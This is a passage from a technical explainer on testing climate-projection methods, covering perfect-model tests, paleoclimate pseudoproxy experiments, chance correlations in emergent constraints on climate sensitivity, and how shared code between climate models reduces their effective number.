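A perfect-model test can also isolate a single assumption, such as the one behind *statistical downscaling*, a way of adding local detail to a climate model's output. This assumption matters to local planners.

A typical global climate model divides the Earth into cells a hundred or more kilometres across, too coarse to distinguish a beach from a city 50 km inland. Researchers therefore compare the model's output for recent decades with local measurements, fit a statistical relation between them, and apply it to the model's projections of the future. They can check the relation against past measurements they didn't use to fit it. But they have to assume *stationarity*, that the relation will still hold when the climate has changed, and no measurement can confirm that yet.

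One team of researchers tested the assumption for daily maximum temperatures in the contiguous United States. They used the output of a global model with 25 km cells in place of local measurements, and blurred the same output to a 200 km grid to make the coarse input. They fitted the relation between the blurred and sharp temperatures for 1979 to 2008, then used it to estimate the sharp temperatures for 2086 to 2095 from the blurred ones. Because they had the original sharp output for both periods, they could measure the error in each.

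Blurring shifted the temperature in a typical cell by roughly 1.5 °C in both periods. Downscaling removed about half of that error in the historical period but only 30 to 40 per cent of it in the future. The errors left after downscaling were 18.5 per cent larger than in the historical period in a simulated future where the land warmed by 5.0 °C, and 38.6 per cent larger in one where it warmed by 7.2 °C. The relation therefore deteriorated faster than the temperature rose.

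These averages hide large differences between places and seasons. The relation held well over much of the central United States, where errors grew by less than 10 per cent, and in winter they hardly grew. It failed in summer and along the coasts. In the warmer future, the average error at a point near Miami was 7.3 °C, and errors along that stretch of coast were more than five times as large as in the historical period.

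This pattern seems to depend on whether the future temperatures lie outside the range used to fit the method. The amount of warming does not explain it. Iowa warmed by about 3 °C more than southeastern Florida, yet its errors grew by less than 15 per cent. At the coast, blurring mixes land temperatures with sea temperatures, which vary little, so the fitted range is narrow and even moderate warming pushes temperatures outside it. In Iowa, hot and cool days already differ so much that a warmer summer stays largely within the range.

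The timing of the errors supports this explanation. The method fits a separate relation for each calendar month, using the days of that month and two weeks on either side. In spring, the errors were larger at the warm end of each month than at the cool end, then dropped when the method switched to the next month's relation, producing a sawtooth pattern over the year. For the hottest month, the extra days all come from cooler months, and the relation held least well at the height of summer.

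A check on past data alone could not have revealed any of this. The historical test made the method look better than it was, even though the researchers fitted the relation to one simulation of the period and scored it on another. The perfect-model test was also too lenient, because the coarse and fine temperatures came from the same simulation. This left out the climate model's own errors, which a real application would add. The test also covered only one downscaling method and one variable, so the percentages should not be applied to others.

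### Reconstructing a past that is already known

The same idea also applies to estimates of past temperatures. Thermometer records with wide coverage begin only in the nineteenth century, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings, corals, ice cores and similar natural records, which climatologists also call proxies. They fit a statistical relation between these records and thermometer readings over the period when both exist, then apply it to earlier centuries. They can't check an estimate for the year 1400 this way, because there are no thermometer readings from that year.

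In a *pseudoproxy experiment*, researchers run the reconstruction method inside a simulation of the last thousand years or so. *Climate models as a test bed for climate reconstruction methods* (Smerdon, 2012) describes four steps. The researchers sample the simulated temperatures at the places and times for which real thermometers and natural records exist. They add random noise to the series that stand for tree rings and corals, because real ones respond to much besides temperature. They then apply the reconstruction method to these data and compare the result with the temperatures the simulation produced.

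How much noise to add is usually the most important choice. If the signal-to-noise ratio is the standard deviation of the temperature signal divided by that of the noise, then the correlation between a noisy record and the local temperature is

$$r = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{1+\text{SNR}^2}}$$

A ratio of 1 gives a correlation of 0.71, and a ratio of 0.25 gives 0.24. Smerdon reports that researchers generally put the ratio for real records between 0.25 and 0.5.

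Noise can flatten a reconstruction as well as blur it. Suppose noise makes up 75 per cent of the variance of a tree-ring record, and a researcher predicts temperature from that record by ordinary regression. The slope of the fitted line is then only a quarter of what it would be without noise, so a century that was 1 °C colder than the mean would appear, on average, 0.25 °C colder. Combining many records reduces both the noise and the flattening, but how much flattening remains depends on the method.

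In 2004 Hans von Storch and his co-authors tested whether this had happened in the best-known reconstruction, the "hockey stick" that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998. It shows small temperature changes over several centuries and then a steep modern rise. Von Storch's group took a simulation from the climate model ECHO-G and placed pseudoproxies in it at the sites of the original records. The method recovered the short-term fluctuations reasonably well but badly underestimated the slow ones. With 75 per cent noise, the reconstructed changes were less than a third as large as the simulated ones. Adding 18 sites in Asia and Africa hardly helped, but averaging the records without a regression preserved most of the slow variation.

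A congressional inquiry into the hockey stick cited the result. The dispute that followed was about both the method von Storch's group had tested and the simulation they used to test it.

### The dispute over the 2004 test

Wahl, Ritson and Ammann (2006), in *Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"*, found that the test had not used the original method. Von Storch's group had removed the long-term trend from the data before fitting the relation, a step Mann, Bradley and Hughes had not taken. Twentieth-century warming is the clearest example in the data of the climate responding to an outside influence. Removing it discarded much of the information the method needs to reconstruct slow changes. In a later version with the trend left in and no noise added, the loss was at most about 0.2 °C, out of a range of about 1.3 °C over the thousand years.

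Von Storch, Zorita and colleagues (2006), in *Response to Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"*, conceded the point and repeated the test with the trend included. The underestimate became smaller in ECHO-G, but they still considered it significant. It also appeared in a second climate model, HadCM3, in all 100 repetitions, each with different random noise. They warned that keeping the trend is also risky, because tree rings can contain trends unrelated to climate, and a method fitted to them will mistake these for temperature. When they gave the pseudoproxies slowly varying noise to imitate such trends, the underestimate grew again.

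The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone would have noticed the fault without a simulated truth. Reconstructions normally have to pass a check against late-nineteenth-century thermometer data that the researchers kept out of the fitting. Wahl and colleagues argued that the altered method misses that period's average temperature by so much that researchers in a real study would have rejected it, and RealClimate agreed. Von Storch and colleagues replied using the 1998 study's own measure of skill, the reduction of error, on which a perfect score is 1. In ECHO-G the altered method scored between 0.26 and 0.61, and the 1998 reconstruction was accepted back to 1600 with a score of 0.53. In HadCM3, the two versions were indistinguishable by this score.

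Both arguments are sound, because they concern different checks. The score uses individual years, so a method can do well on it by following the yearly ups and downs while flattening the slow changes. A comparison of average temperatures would have exposed the fault in ECHO-G. The exchange shows that passing a check over a few decades is weak evidence that a method will perform well over centuries.

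In *Testing the Fidelity of Methods Used in Proxy-Based Reconstructions of Past Climate*, Mann, Rutherford and colleagues (2005) objected to the ECHO-G simulation. The run began in the year 1000 with the warm conditions of the twentieth century, so part of its later cooling was probably the simulated climate adjusting after an unrealistic start. It also assumed changes in the sun's output about twice as large as other studies did. A method fitted to the twentieth century cannot be expected to reconstruct a pattern absent from that century, and failing to do so is not a defect if the pattern never occurred on Earth.

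Mann and colleagues ran their own test in a different simulation, after correcting a small drift in it. They concluded that two common types of reconstruction should be reliable within their stated uncertainties. But the more elaborate of the two was a newer method than the one from 1998, although it gives a similar result on the same real records. The simpler one, which averages the records and rescales the result, underestimated slow changes slightly at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and significantly at 0.25, the noisy end of Smerdon's range for real records.

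In a review, Smerdon agrees with von Storch on the main point. The first pseudoproxy experiments did show that the 1998 method lost slow variation, and later work indicated that the loss did not depend on the choice of simulation. These results do not show that every reconstruction is too flat. Later experiments gave mixed results, and several methods recovered the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere well at realistic noise levels. Most of the successful regression methods allowed for noise in the thermometer data as well as in the natural records.

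### What every perfect-model test assumes

A perfect-model test measures how well a method predicts simulations. We can apply the score to the Earth only if we assume that the Earth resembles another draw from the ensemble, meaning that the relation between its present and future climate would not distinguish it from the simulations. Under that assumption, the average error in the test is a fair estimate of the method's error for the Earth, and intervals that covered 90 per cent of the simulated outcomes have a 90 per cent chance of covering the real one. The assumption fails if, for instance, all the climate models share an error.

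Some prediction methods make a version of this assumption themselves. Method D in the European test, for example, treats climate models as statistically indistinguishable from the truth. Leaving one model out cannot reveal a problem with this, because the held-out model stands in for the truth and the assumption is therefore correct by construction. O'Reilly and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing the pseudo-observations from a newer ensemble, CMIP6. This tests how a method performs when the world differs somewhat from its calibration set, though several CMIP6 models are direct successors of CMIP5 models.

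The resemblance between the simulations and the real climate can be checked for the present day. When O'Reilly and colleagues applied the five methods to real observations of European summers, the projections changed only modestly. The combined projection for 2041–2060 had a median warming of less than 2 °C in Northern Europe and more than 2 °C in the other two regions. In the test, the same methods had often shifted the projections much further. The real record is evidently more consistent with the CMIP5 ensemble than many of the CMIP6 simulations were. Since the largest gains in the test came from simulations unlike CMIP5, the average gain over all 125 simulations probably overstates how much the real observations improve the projections for Europe.

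The future half is harder to check. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest giving the methods only the earlier part of the real record and scoring them on the later part. That would test them on the actual Earth, but on only one case instead of 125. Modellers also use observations to tune their climate models, so the later part of the record would not be fully independent of the models.

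## Chance correlations and the test of a new generation of climate models

A perfect-model test gives a proxy too high a score if the researcher found it by searching the same climate models, and the error grows with the number of proxies the researcher tried. A climate model produces many variables, and researchers can average each over different regions, heights and seasons, so candidate proxies always far outnumber the climate models available to test them.

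### Screening a thousand candidates

Suppose a researcher has ten climate models and a proxy whose correlation with warming across them is r. The usual significance test is based on how often a correlation that strong would arise if the proxy and the warming were unrelated. For n climate models, the researcher calculates

$$t = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up t in a standard table. With ten climate models, an unrelated proxy has a correlation above about 0.63 in size 5 per cent of the time, and by convention anything stronger is significant.

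That convention suits a researcher who tests one proxy. But if the researcher screens 1,000 candidates unrelated to warming, about 50 will pass. The strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.88 and so appear to explain more than three quarters of the variance. With a larger ensemble of 30 climate models, the threshold falls to 0.36 and the strongest false correlation to about 0.58, but about 50 candidates still pass.

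One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of candidates, which keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5 per cent. But with ten climate models and 1,000 candidates, this requires a correlation of about 0.94, and few real proxies correlate that strongly. The researcher also has to know how many candidates there were, including those that other people tried and never published.

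Testing the survivors on new climate models works better. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidates have a true correlation of 0.5 with warming and the other 980 have none. Screening on ten climate models passes about 49 false proxies and only 6 or 7 real ones. If the researcher tests these on ten new climate models and requires the correlation to keep the same sign, about one false proxy and two real ones remain. Most of the remaining proxies are real, but 18 of the 20 real ones have been lost, because a true correlation of 0.5 passes a test on ten climate models only about one time in three. With 30 climate models in each round, about 14 of the 20 real proxies would remain, along with one false one.

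### Searching CMIP5 for predictors of climate sensitivity

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) deliberately ran such a search in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*. They correlated the climate sensitivity of 28 CMIP5 climate models with 41,741 features of the models' present-day climate. These features covered the average, year-to-year variation and seasonal swing of 48 variables in different latitude bands, seasons and layers of the atmosphere.

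Caldwell and colleagues then counted the features whose correlation with climate sensitivity was above 0.7 in size. If the 28 climate models were independent, chance would produce one or two on average, but the number would vary widely because many of the features are related. When one measure of tropical temperature happens to correlate with climate sensitivity, dozens of others will too. They therefore replaced the 28 real sensitivities with random numbers, left the features unchanged, and counted again, repeating this 1,000 times. The real count was higher than 95 per cent of the random counts, so some of the strongest correlations seemed to be more than luck.

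Caldwell and colleagues went on to show that this first test was flawed because some of the climate models were closely related. If an ensemble consisted of 14 climate models, each included twice, its correlations would be the same as without the copies. But random data would give each copy its own value, and 28 unrelated values are much less likely than 14 to produce a strong correlation by chance. The random counts would therefore be too low, making the real count look more impressive than it is. When Caldwell and colleagues removed the closest relatives from CMIP5, the real count hardly changed until at least four climate models were gone, which suggested that the 28 were equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The real count was only about equal to the 95th percentile of the counts from random data for 24 models.

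In their final test, they combined the 28 climate models into a smaller number of statistically independent composites. Since nobody knows how many independent climate models CMIP5 contains, they repeated the test for every reasonable number. The 41,741 features never produced more strong correlations than the 95th percentile of the random counts, so as a set they did no better than chance.

A few of the correlations may still be real, because the test concerns the collection as a whole. A weak but real relation would be lost among the many chance correlations. A strong one would mean that a single feature of today's climate accounts for half of the differences in warming, which Caldwell and colleagues thought unlikely for such a complex system. They recommend treating the strongest correlations, which were related to the Southern Ocean, as ideas to test with physics.

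If a researcher starts with a physical explanation and tests only the relation it implies, the ordinary threshold is adequate. An explanation found after the correlation is weaker evidence. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, point out that so many parts of the climate influence each other that some real mechanism will partly explain many of the correlations a search finds. A plausible explanation is therefore not enough to distinguish real relations from those due to chance.

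### Why new climate models are a stronger test

Researchers cannot have chosen a relation for its fit to CMIP6 if they published it before CMIP6 existed. Leaving one climate model out of the old ensemble does not rule out selection for fit to the removed model, because that model was there when somebody picked the proxy. A chance correlation across 28 climate models also persists in almost any 27 of them. A researcher could in principle repeat the entire search without the removed model in each round, but nobody can repeat the years of reading and discussion through which a field settles on a proxy, and all the old models contributed to those.

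A new generation also includes models unlike the old ones. Climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5 and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6. The new models are not fully independent of their predecessors, but checking whether a correlation holds in them is the best test available short of waiting for the climate to change.

The first results were poor. In *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein examined 19 published constraints and found only four credible. They could also re-test five constraints derived from older ensembles, and only one held in CMIP5.

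### Eleven constraints on climate sensitivity in CMIP6

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) carried out the most systematic re-test in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*. They fitted each of 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity, all older than CMIP6, first to CMIP5 and then to CMIP6. They chose these 11 because their software could already calculate them. Ten involve clouds directly or indirectly, and the other is the constraint from temperature fluctuations by Cox and his co-authors.

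| Observable in the present climate | Variance explained, CMIP5 | Variance explained, CMIP6 | Best estimate, CMIP5 (°C) | Best estimate, CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the reflectivity of low tropical clouds as the sea surface warms | 38% | 12% | 3.72 | 4.32 |
| Year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature | 31% | 1% | 3.03 | 3.71 |
| Southward extent of the tropical air circulation | 18% | under 1% | 2.97 | 3.75 |
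| Large-scale mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere | 28% | 3% | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Small-scale mixing in the same layer | 13% | 12% | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Sum of the large-scale and small-scale mixing | 41% | 16% | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| Error in the vertical profile of tropical humidity | 8% | 5%, with the slope reversed | 3.30 | 3.77 |
| Error in humidity, southern minus northern tropical Pacific | 24% | 6% | 3.88 | 4.15 |
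| Error in rainfall over the southeastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with the southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% | 3.74 | 4.21 |
| Seasonal response of low ocean clouds to sea surface temperature | 5% | 62% | 3.35 | 3.79 |

Ten of the 11 relations became weaker, and the average share of variance those ten explained fell from about 27 per cent to about 7 per cent. Even a proxy that explains 27 per cent of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 15 per cent compared with guessing the ensemble average. At 7 per cent, the reduction is about 4 per cent.

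Some of the decline had already happened within CMIP5. The temperature-fluctuation constraint explained 59 per cent of the variance in the original paper's 16 climate models, but only 31 per cent when Schlund and colleagues used all the CMIP5 output they could get.

The best estimates rose by 12 per cent on average, from about 3.5 to about 3.9 °C, although both fits used observations of the same real climate. The fitted lines moved up because the new ensemble, CMIP6, contains more climate models with a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, and their present-day observables did not shift in a way that would have predicted this. If a relation explains almost none of the variance, its line is nearly flat and its best estimate is close to the average sensitivity of whichever ensemble the researcher used.

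The 66 per cent ranges widened by 51 per cent on average. This is probably largely because the climate models' own sensitivities span a range 46 per cent wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. But an emergent constraint is supposed to give a narrow range even when the models' sensitivities differ widely.

Five of the 11 relations would still pass the 5 per cent test in CMIP6, compared with eight in CMIP5. Chance would produce about one pass in every 20 tests, so the 11 relations show some real skill, as Schlund and colleagues say. But five is a generous count, because one of those relations is the small-scale mixing and another is the sum that includes it.

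The strangest result is for the constraint based on the seasonal response of low ocean clouds, which explained 5 per cent of the variance in CMIP5 and 62 per cent in CMIP6. A correlation that strong in unseen climate models is very unlikely to be luck. But on nearly the same CMIP5 models as the original study used, the constraint explained 38 per cent, and adding 11 more CMIP5 models reduced this to 5 per cent. Schlund and colleagues conclude that the relation depends heavily on which climate models are included, that the same may be true of other constraints, and that researchers may commonly be using too few climate models for a stable result.

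### Luck, or a mechanism that no longer dominates

Schlund and colleagues suggest that the general decline may have occurred because some of the relations were coincidences in a small ensemble, but they think the main cause is more likely a change in how climate models represent clouds.

In CMIP5, the climate models' sensitivities differed mostly because of low clouds in the dry subtropics. These differences were so large that almost anything connected with them also correlated with climate sensitivity. Williamson and colleagues describe how the 2018 evaluation of 19 constraints found that several apparently different observables, including the mixing of tropical air and fluctuations in global temperature, were all strongly correlated with how clouds change the amount of sunlight reflected as the planet warms. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean are also an important reason why some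 models have a high sensitivity, and observables that track subtropical clouds contain little information about the Southern Ocean ones.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose sensitivity varies across an ensemble for two unrelated reasons, with subtropical clouds accounting for 80 per cent of the variance and Southern Ocean clouds for the rest. A perfect measure of subtropical clouds would explain that 80 per cent. If the variance from Southern Ocean clouds is four times as large in the next ensemble and the variance from subtropical clouds is unchanged, the same measure explains only 50 per cent. The proxy still measures subtropical clouds perfectly, but they are no longer the main reason the climate models disagree.

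Explained variance falls whether a relation was a coincidence or its mechanism has been diluted, so the re-test alone cannot distinguish the two. A researcher could check whether each observable still predicts the cloud process it was meant to capture. Much like Hall and colleagues in 2019, Schlund and colleagues recommend treating these relations as constraints on individual processes. To constrain climate sensitivity itself, they suggest combining several processes in one prediction.

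The distinction makes little difference to anyone who had relied on the published ranges. The constraint works only while one process dominates. Nobody can check whether that is true of the Earth, and the narrow ranges did not allow for the possibility that it isn't.

They see more promise in observables that reflect all the feedbacks together. For example, other researchers used recent global warming to constrain the transient response to greenhouse gases and got similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6. Such constraints depend instead on assumptions about aerosols and natural variability, which could also be wrong.

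### The same test for snow and sea ice

The snow albedo constraint did much better. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found that the relation between the spring retreat of snow and the long-term feedback was as strong in CMIP6 as in the earlier generations, CMIP3 and CMIP5.

Arctic sea ice has a similar constraint, because it also retreats every year and exposes a darker surface. The relation between the seasonal and the long-term feedback persisted in CMIP6 but changed somewhat and weakened slightly. In slides with the same title, Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2020) link the change to larger errors in the ice thickness that CMIP6 models simulate for the recent past. This is physically plausible because warmth that melts thin ice down to open water will only thin a thick sheet, which stays white.

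The test was easier for snow and sea ice in one respect, because the change that disrupted the constraints on climate sensitivity hardly affected their feedback. Climate sensitivity rose between the generations largely because of clouds, while the average albedo feedback from northern snow and ice stayed in line with earlier ensembles, at about 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. This is a reason to predict one process at a time, since a change elsewhere in the system is less likely to matter. Hall and colleagues report another success of this kind. Across climate models, the carbon that tropical land loses as the climate warms is related to how strongly the yearly growth of atmospheric carbon dioxide responds to temperature, and this relation was as strong in CMIP5 as in the ensemble where researchers had found it.

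The constraint is reliable, but it has not made the climate models agree. Hall and Qu had hoped that modellers would correct their simulated snow and that the projections would converge. The spread in both seasonal feedbacks was almost the same in CMIP6 as in CMIP5. Many climate models had improved, more for sea ice than for snow, but a few with very unrealistic snow cover, surface albedo or ice thickness kept the spread wide.

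### Controlling-factor analysis

Nowack and Watson-Parris conclude from results like these that researchers should judge every constraint by its predictive skill on data not used to fit it, as well as by its physical plausibility. They see three weaknesses in the usual emergent constraint: its link between present and future is indirect, it describes a complicated system with one or two numbers, and researchers can find it by searching until something correlates.

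Their alternative is *controlling-factor analysis*. Instead of one line across the ensemble, it fits a relation within each climate model, from its month-to-month variations, and then checks whether the same relation also describes that model's future. It has five steps:

1. Choose a target y, such as the effect of clouds on sunlight at one location, and the surrounding conditions X that physically control it, such as temperature and the stability of the air.
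2. Using historical data only, fit a function f that predicts y from X. Do this separately for each climate model and for the real observations.
3. Test each function on historical years left out of the fitting, preferably including an extreme one such as the El Niño of 2015–16.
4. For each climate model, insert its own simulated future change in X into its own function, and compare the predicted change in y with the simulated one.
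5. If the predictions are good across the ensemble, take the function fitted to real observations and insert each climate model's future change in X. Widen the resulting range by the errors found in step 4.

In symbols, where k labels a climate model and Δ means a future change, step 4 tests whether

$$\Delta y_k \approx f_k(\Delta X_k)$$

and step 5 calculates

$$\Delta y_k^{\text{constrained}} = f_{\text{obs}}(\Delta X_k)$$

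The simulated future of y is not used in fitting the function. The function is also fitted to hundreds of months of data, whereas an emergent constraint is typically fitted to 10 to 60 climate models, so the function can include many more variables with less risk of matching noise.

Nowack and Watson-Parris illustrate the method with a 2021 study by Paulo Ceppi and Nowack of the global cloud feedback, which is how much changes in clouds amplify or dampen warming. Ceppi and Nowack predicted the clouds at each point from surface temperature and air stability over a surrounding area of 105 degrees of longitude by 55 of latitude. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small so that many related inputs do not make the fit unstable. They fitted the regressions to ordinary monthly variations and tested them on simulations in which carbon dioxide abruptly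 quadruples. Across 52 climate models from CMIP5 and CMIP6, the correlation between the predicted and the simulated cloud feedback was 0.87.

A correlation of 0.87 explains about 76 per cent of the variance, far more than most of the 11 constraints on climate sensitivity explained even in CMIP5. But the two figures measure different things, because the cloud functions received each climate model's own future temperatures and air stability as inputs, which nobody has for the Earth. The correlation is good evidence that the link between clouds and their surroundings stays the same as the climate warms, but it does not mean that present observations alone predict the cloud feedback that accurately. Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge that the method does not reduce the uncertainty in the future conditions.

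A second example shows what step 4 can catch. When carbon dioxide quadruples, some climate models simulate almost no change in the water vapour entering the stratosphere, and others simulate more than a tripling. Nowack and co-authors predicted this change from temperatures around the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. Functions that were linear in the amount of vapour increasingly underestimated the larger changes, because the amount of vapour air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature. If each degree added 12 per cent, for instance, a straight line would predict 2.2 times the original amount after ten degrees of warming, while compound growth gives 3.1 times. The two are hard to tell apart over the small variations in the historical record. Fitting the logarithm of the vapour amount instead brought the predictions into good agreement with the simulations.

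In this case, physicists already knew the reason for the logarithm. If researchers instead tried many transformations or sets of controlling factors and kept whichever scored best in step 4, the simulated futures would no longer be held out, and the more options they tried, the more likely it would be that one scored well by chance.

### Errors that no new ensemble reveals

Researchers will not always be able to derive the right transformation from physics. If a relation bends outside the observed range, the test detects this only if the simulations extend far enough and bend in the right place. Nowack and Watson-Parris are particularly concerned about aerosols. Researchers define aerosols' effect on climate relative to a pre-industrial atmosphere that nobody measured, and clouds are known to respond non-linearly to aerosols. Nowack and Watson-Parris suggest looking for unusually clean air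 today as a partial substitute for the pre-industrial atmosphere.

A hidden third variable can also create a relation between x and y that disappears in a warmer climate. Nowack and Watson-Parris expect such a relation to predict poorly in the simulations with quadrupled carbon dioxide, so a bad score serves as a warning. This check is reliable only if the climate models simulate the third variable and its effects realistically, because otherwise a relation can score very well and still fail on Earth.

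*Climate emulators*, machine-learning programs that imitate a climate model using a fraction of the computation, raise the same problem. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) proposes to test them on differences between seasons. It argues that the laws of physics are the same in every season and in the future, so an emulator that performs consistently across the seasons has probably learned relations that will hold in a changed climate. Seasonal data are plentiful, and the snow constraint shows that they can be informative. But a statistical relation fitted to present data can change even though the laws of physics stay the same, and the hottest future summers will be hotter than any present season. In the downscaling test described earlier, the fitted relation held least well at the height of summer.

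Nowack and Watson-Parris say that checking a climate model against the record used to tune it is like scoring a machine-learning system on its own training data. They propose that all modelling groups agree to tune only on data up to a fixed date, such as 2005, which would leave about two decades of observations as a held-out set. Those observations would test how well the models simulate recent trends, but not how well they simulate the response to several more degrees of warming.

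Nowack and Watson-Parris use the term "blind spot" for a process missing from every climate model, and think that recent changes in Southern Hemisphere sea surface temperature may point to one. They suggest constructing hypothetical future conditions that include the suspected process and checking how much the constrained projection changes. This gives some idea of how much the missing process could matter, but only if someone already suspects it.

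## Related climate models and the errors they share

A proxy can pass a perfect-model test and still fail on the Earth, even if nobody found it by searching. One reason is that the held-out climate model may be a near copy of one in the calibration set, which makes its future too easy to predict. Another is that all the models may simplify a process in the same way, which can create a tight relation between present and future that the real climate doesn't follow. Researchers can deal with near copies by holding out all related models together, but no choice of held-out set will reveal an error that every model shares.

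### Shared code

Writing a climate model from scratch takes a lot of work, so research groups reuse each other's components. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) found that more than a quarter of 36 CMIP5 climate models used some version of the same atmosphere code. One of them, FIO-ESM, shares its atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code with another, CCSM4, and adds a treatment of ocean surface waves. Some pairs of models differ only in resolution.

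*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by the similarity of their temperature or precipitation patterns in control runs. The groups matched many of the known relationships between models, with strong similarities between models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmosphere component, and successive versions of one model. *Common errors in the regional atmospheric circulation* (Brands) also found comparatively strong correlations between the error patterns of models with similar atmosphere components.

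Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the CMIP5 models agreed better with observations than earlier ones and that the poorest models had disappeared, but that most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors. A relation found in one ensemble may therefore reappear in the next partly because the two share code.

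Two climate models could resemble each other because both are nearly perfect. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell checked this by condensing seven variables of each model's present climate into a position in a nine-dimensional space and measuring the distances between the models. Some pairs were closer together than any pair in 100,000 sets of random points. But when they added the real climate to the same space, no model was closer to it than chance would predict, so accuracy does not explain why the related models were so similar.

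### Counting independent climate models

Forty related systems contain less information than forty unrelated ones. For groups of equal size, statisticians have a simple formula for how much less. If there are n systems in groups of m, and r is the correlation between members of the same group, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

The effective number of systems is the number of unrelated systems whose average would be as precise as the average of the n related ones. Averaging n unrelated values divides the variance of a single value by n. If the values come in groups of m, with correlation r between values in the same group, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r.

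For 40 systems in 8 groups of 5, with r = 0.8, the effective number is 40/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 9.5. It would be 40 if r were 0, and 8, one for each group, if r were 1. Doubling each group to 10 would raise the effective number only to 9.8, so 40 more related systems would add less information than one unrelated system. The same arithmetic applies to language models that descend from a common base model.

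For a correlation between a proxy x and a target y, the r in the formula is roughly the product of the within-group correlations of x and of y. If both are 0.8, r is 0.64 and the effective number of models is about 11. A correlation of 0.31 would pass the usual 5 per cent test with 40 independent climate models, but with 11 it would have to be about 0.60.

Real families differ in size, and nobody knows r in advance. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell instead estimated the effective number from the distances between climate models. They found that their 36 models were equivalent to 22.5 or 15.5 independent ones, depending on how close two models had to be to count as similar. Caldwell and colleagues had earlier used a different method and found a much smaller reduction, with 28 models equivalent to about 24.

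### Weighting by independence

If every climate model counts equally in an average, a widely copied one has too much influence. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell give each climate model i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(d_{ij}/D)^2}}$$

where d is the distance between two climate models and D is the distance within which they count as similar. A model with no close relatives has a weight of nearly 1. Identical twins get half each, so adding an exact copy changes nothing. Two models exactly D apart, with no other relatives, get 0.73 each. The effective number is the sum of the weights, and it depends on D because the weights do.

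Counting one model per institution would be simpler, but different institutions share code, and a single institution sometimes submits models with very different components. Tracing the code is more direct. In 2015 Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell thought this would be a monumental undertaking, but Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that Kuma and colleagues have since produced a code-based genealogy of 167 climate models. Even a perfect genealogy would leave some doubt about how much to correct for shared code because, as Williamson and colleagues point out, climate models with closely related code can still have very different values of x and y.

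Weighting related climate models can correct an average, but Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell say that a regression is only safe once those models have been removed. Their procedure removes one model at a time, based on both its independence and its agreement with observations. Using independence alone would tend to discard good models and keep bad ones, because modelling groups copy good models more often. Removing the first ten models had little effect on the effective number of models, so they had contributed almost no independent information.

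A further reason to remove relatives in a perfect-model test is that when one of two twins stands in for the real world, the other has no relative left in the calibration set, so its weight returns to 1. Suppose future warming varies across an ensemble with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a method predicts it by copying whichever climate model best matches the pseudo-observations. If that model is a sibling whose warming has a correlation of 0.8 with the held-out model's, the typical error is √(2 × 0.2), or 0.63 °C. Guessing the ensemble average would give an error of about 1 °C, so the method appears to have considerable skill. If present climate helps predict future warming only because related models resemble each other, removing the siblings raises the error to √2, or 1.41 °C, which is worse than guessing the average. The error without siblings is the relevant one for the Earth, which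 has none in the ensemble.

A straight line fitted to dozens of climate models depends much less on any one related model, so the effect is usually smaller. For the weighting method in the European test, O'Reilly and colleagues estimated that leaving in direct predecessors gave a benefit of only a few percentage points.

### When a simplification creates the relation

Even models with unrelated code can contain the same mistake. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, explain the danger using *perturbed-parameter ensembles*, in which researchers run a single climate model many times with different settings. Emergent constraints are easy to find in such an ensemble because the present and future climates both depend on the same few settings. Almost any observable affected by those settings will correlate with future warming.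 Piani and co-authors (2005) found such relations with climate sensitivity in an ensemble large enough to rule out chance, but the relations predicted the sensitivities of other climate models poorly.

In that case there were other climate models to test the relations on. An ensemble like CMIP5 is already the widest sample available, so Sanderson and colleagues built a small example in which they knew what was missing. They compared two very simple climate models. One is Hasselmann's equation, which has a single layer, here with T for the warming and F for the forcing. The other adds a deep ocean with its own temperature T₀ and heat capacity C₀:

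$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T - \varepsilon\gamma\,(T - T_0), \qquad C_0\,\frac{dT_0}{dt} = \gamma\,(T - T_0)$$

Here γ determines how quickly heat moves into the deep ocean, and ε adjusts the effect of that transfer on the surface. Sanderson and colleagues made 50 versions of each model with different parameters. In every version the forcing rose steadily for 140 years, to about 7 watts per square metre, and then stayed level for another 140, with random noise throughout. They chose the parameters so that the two sets of versions had a similar range of warming after 140 years.

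They then tried three predictors of the warming in years 140 and 280:

| Predictor | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by year 70 | Predicts both years well | Predicts year 140 well, year 280 much less well |
| Feedback factor λ | Almost perfect for both years | Weak |
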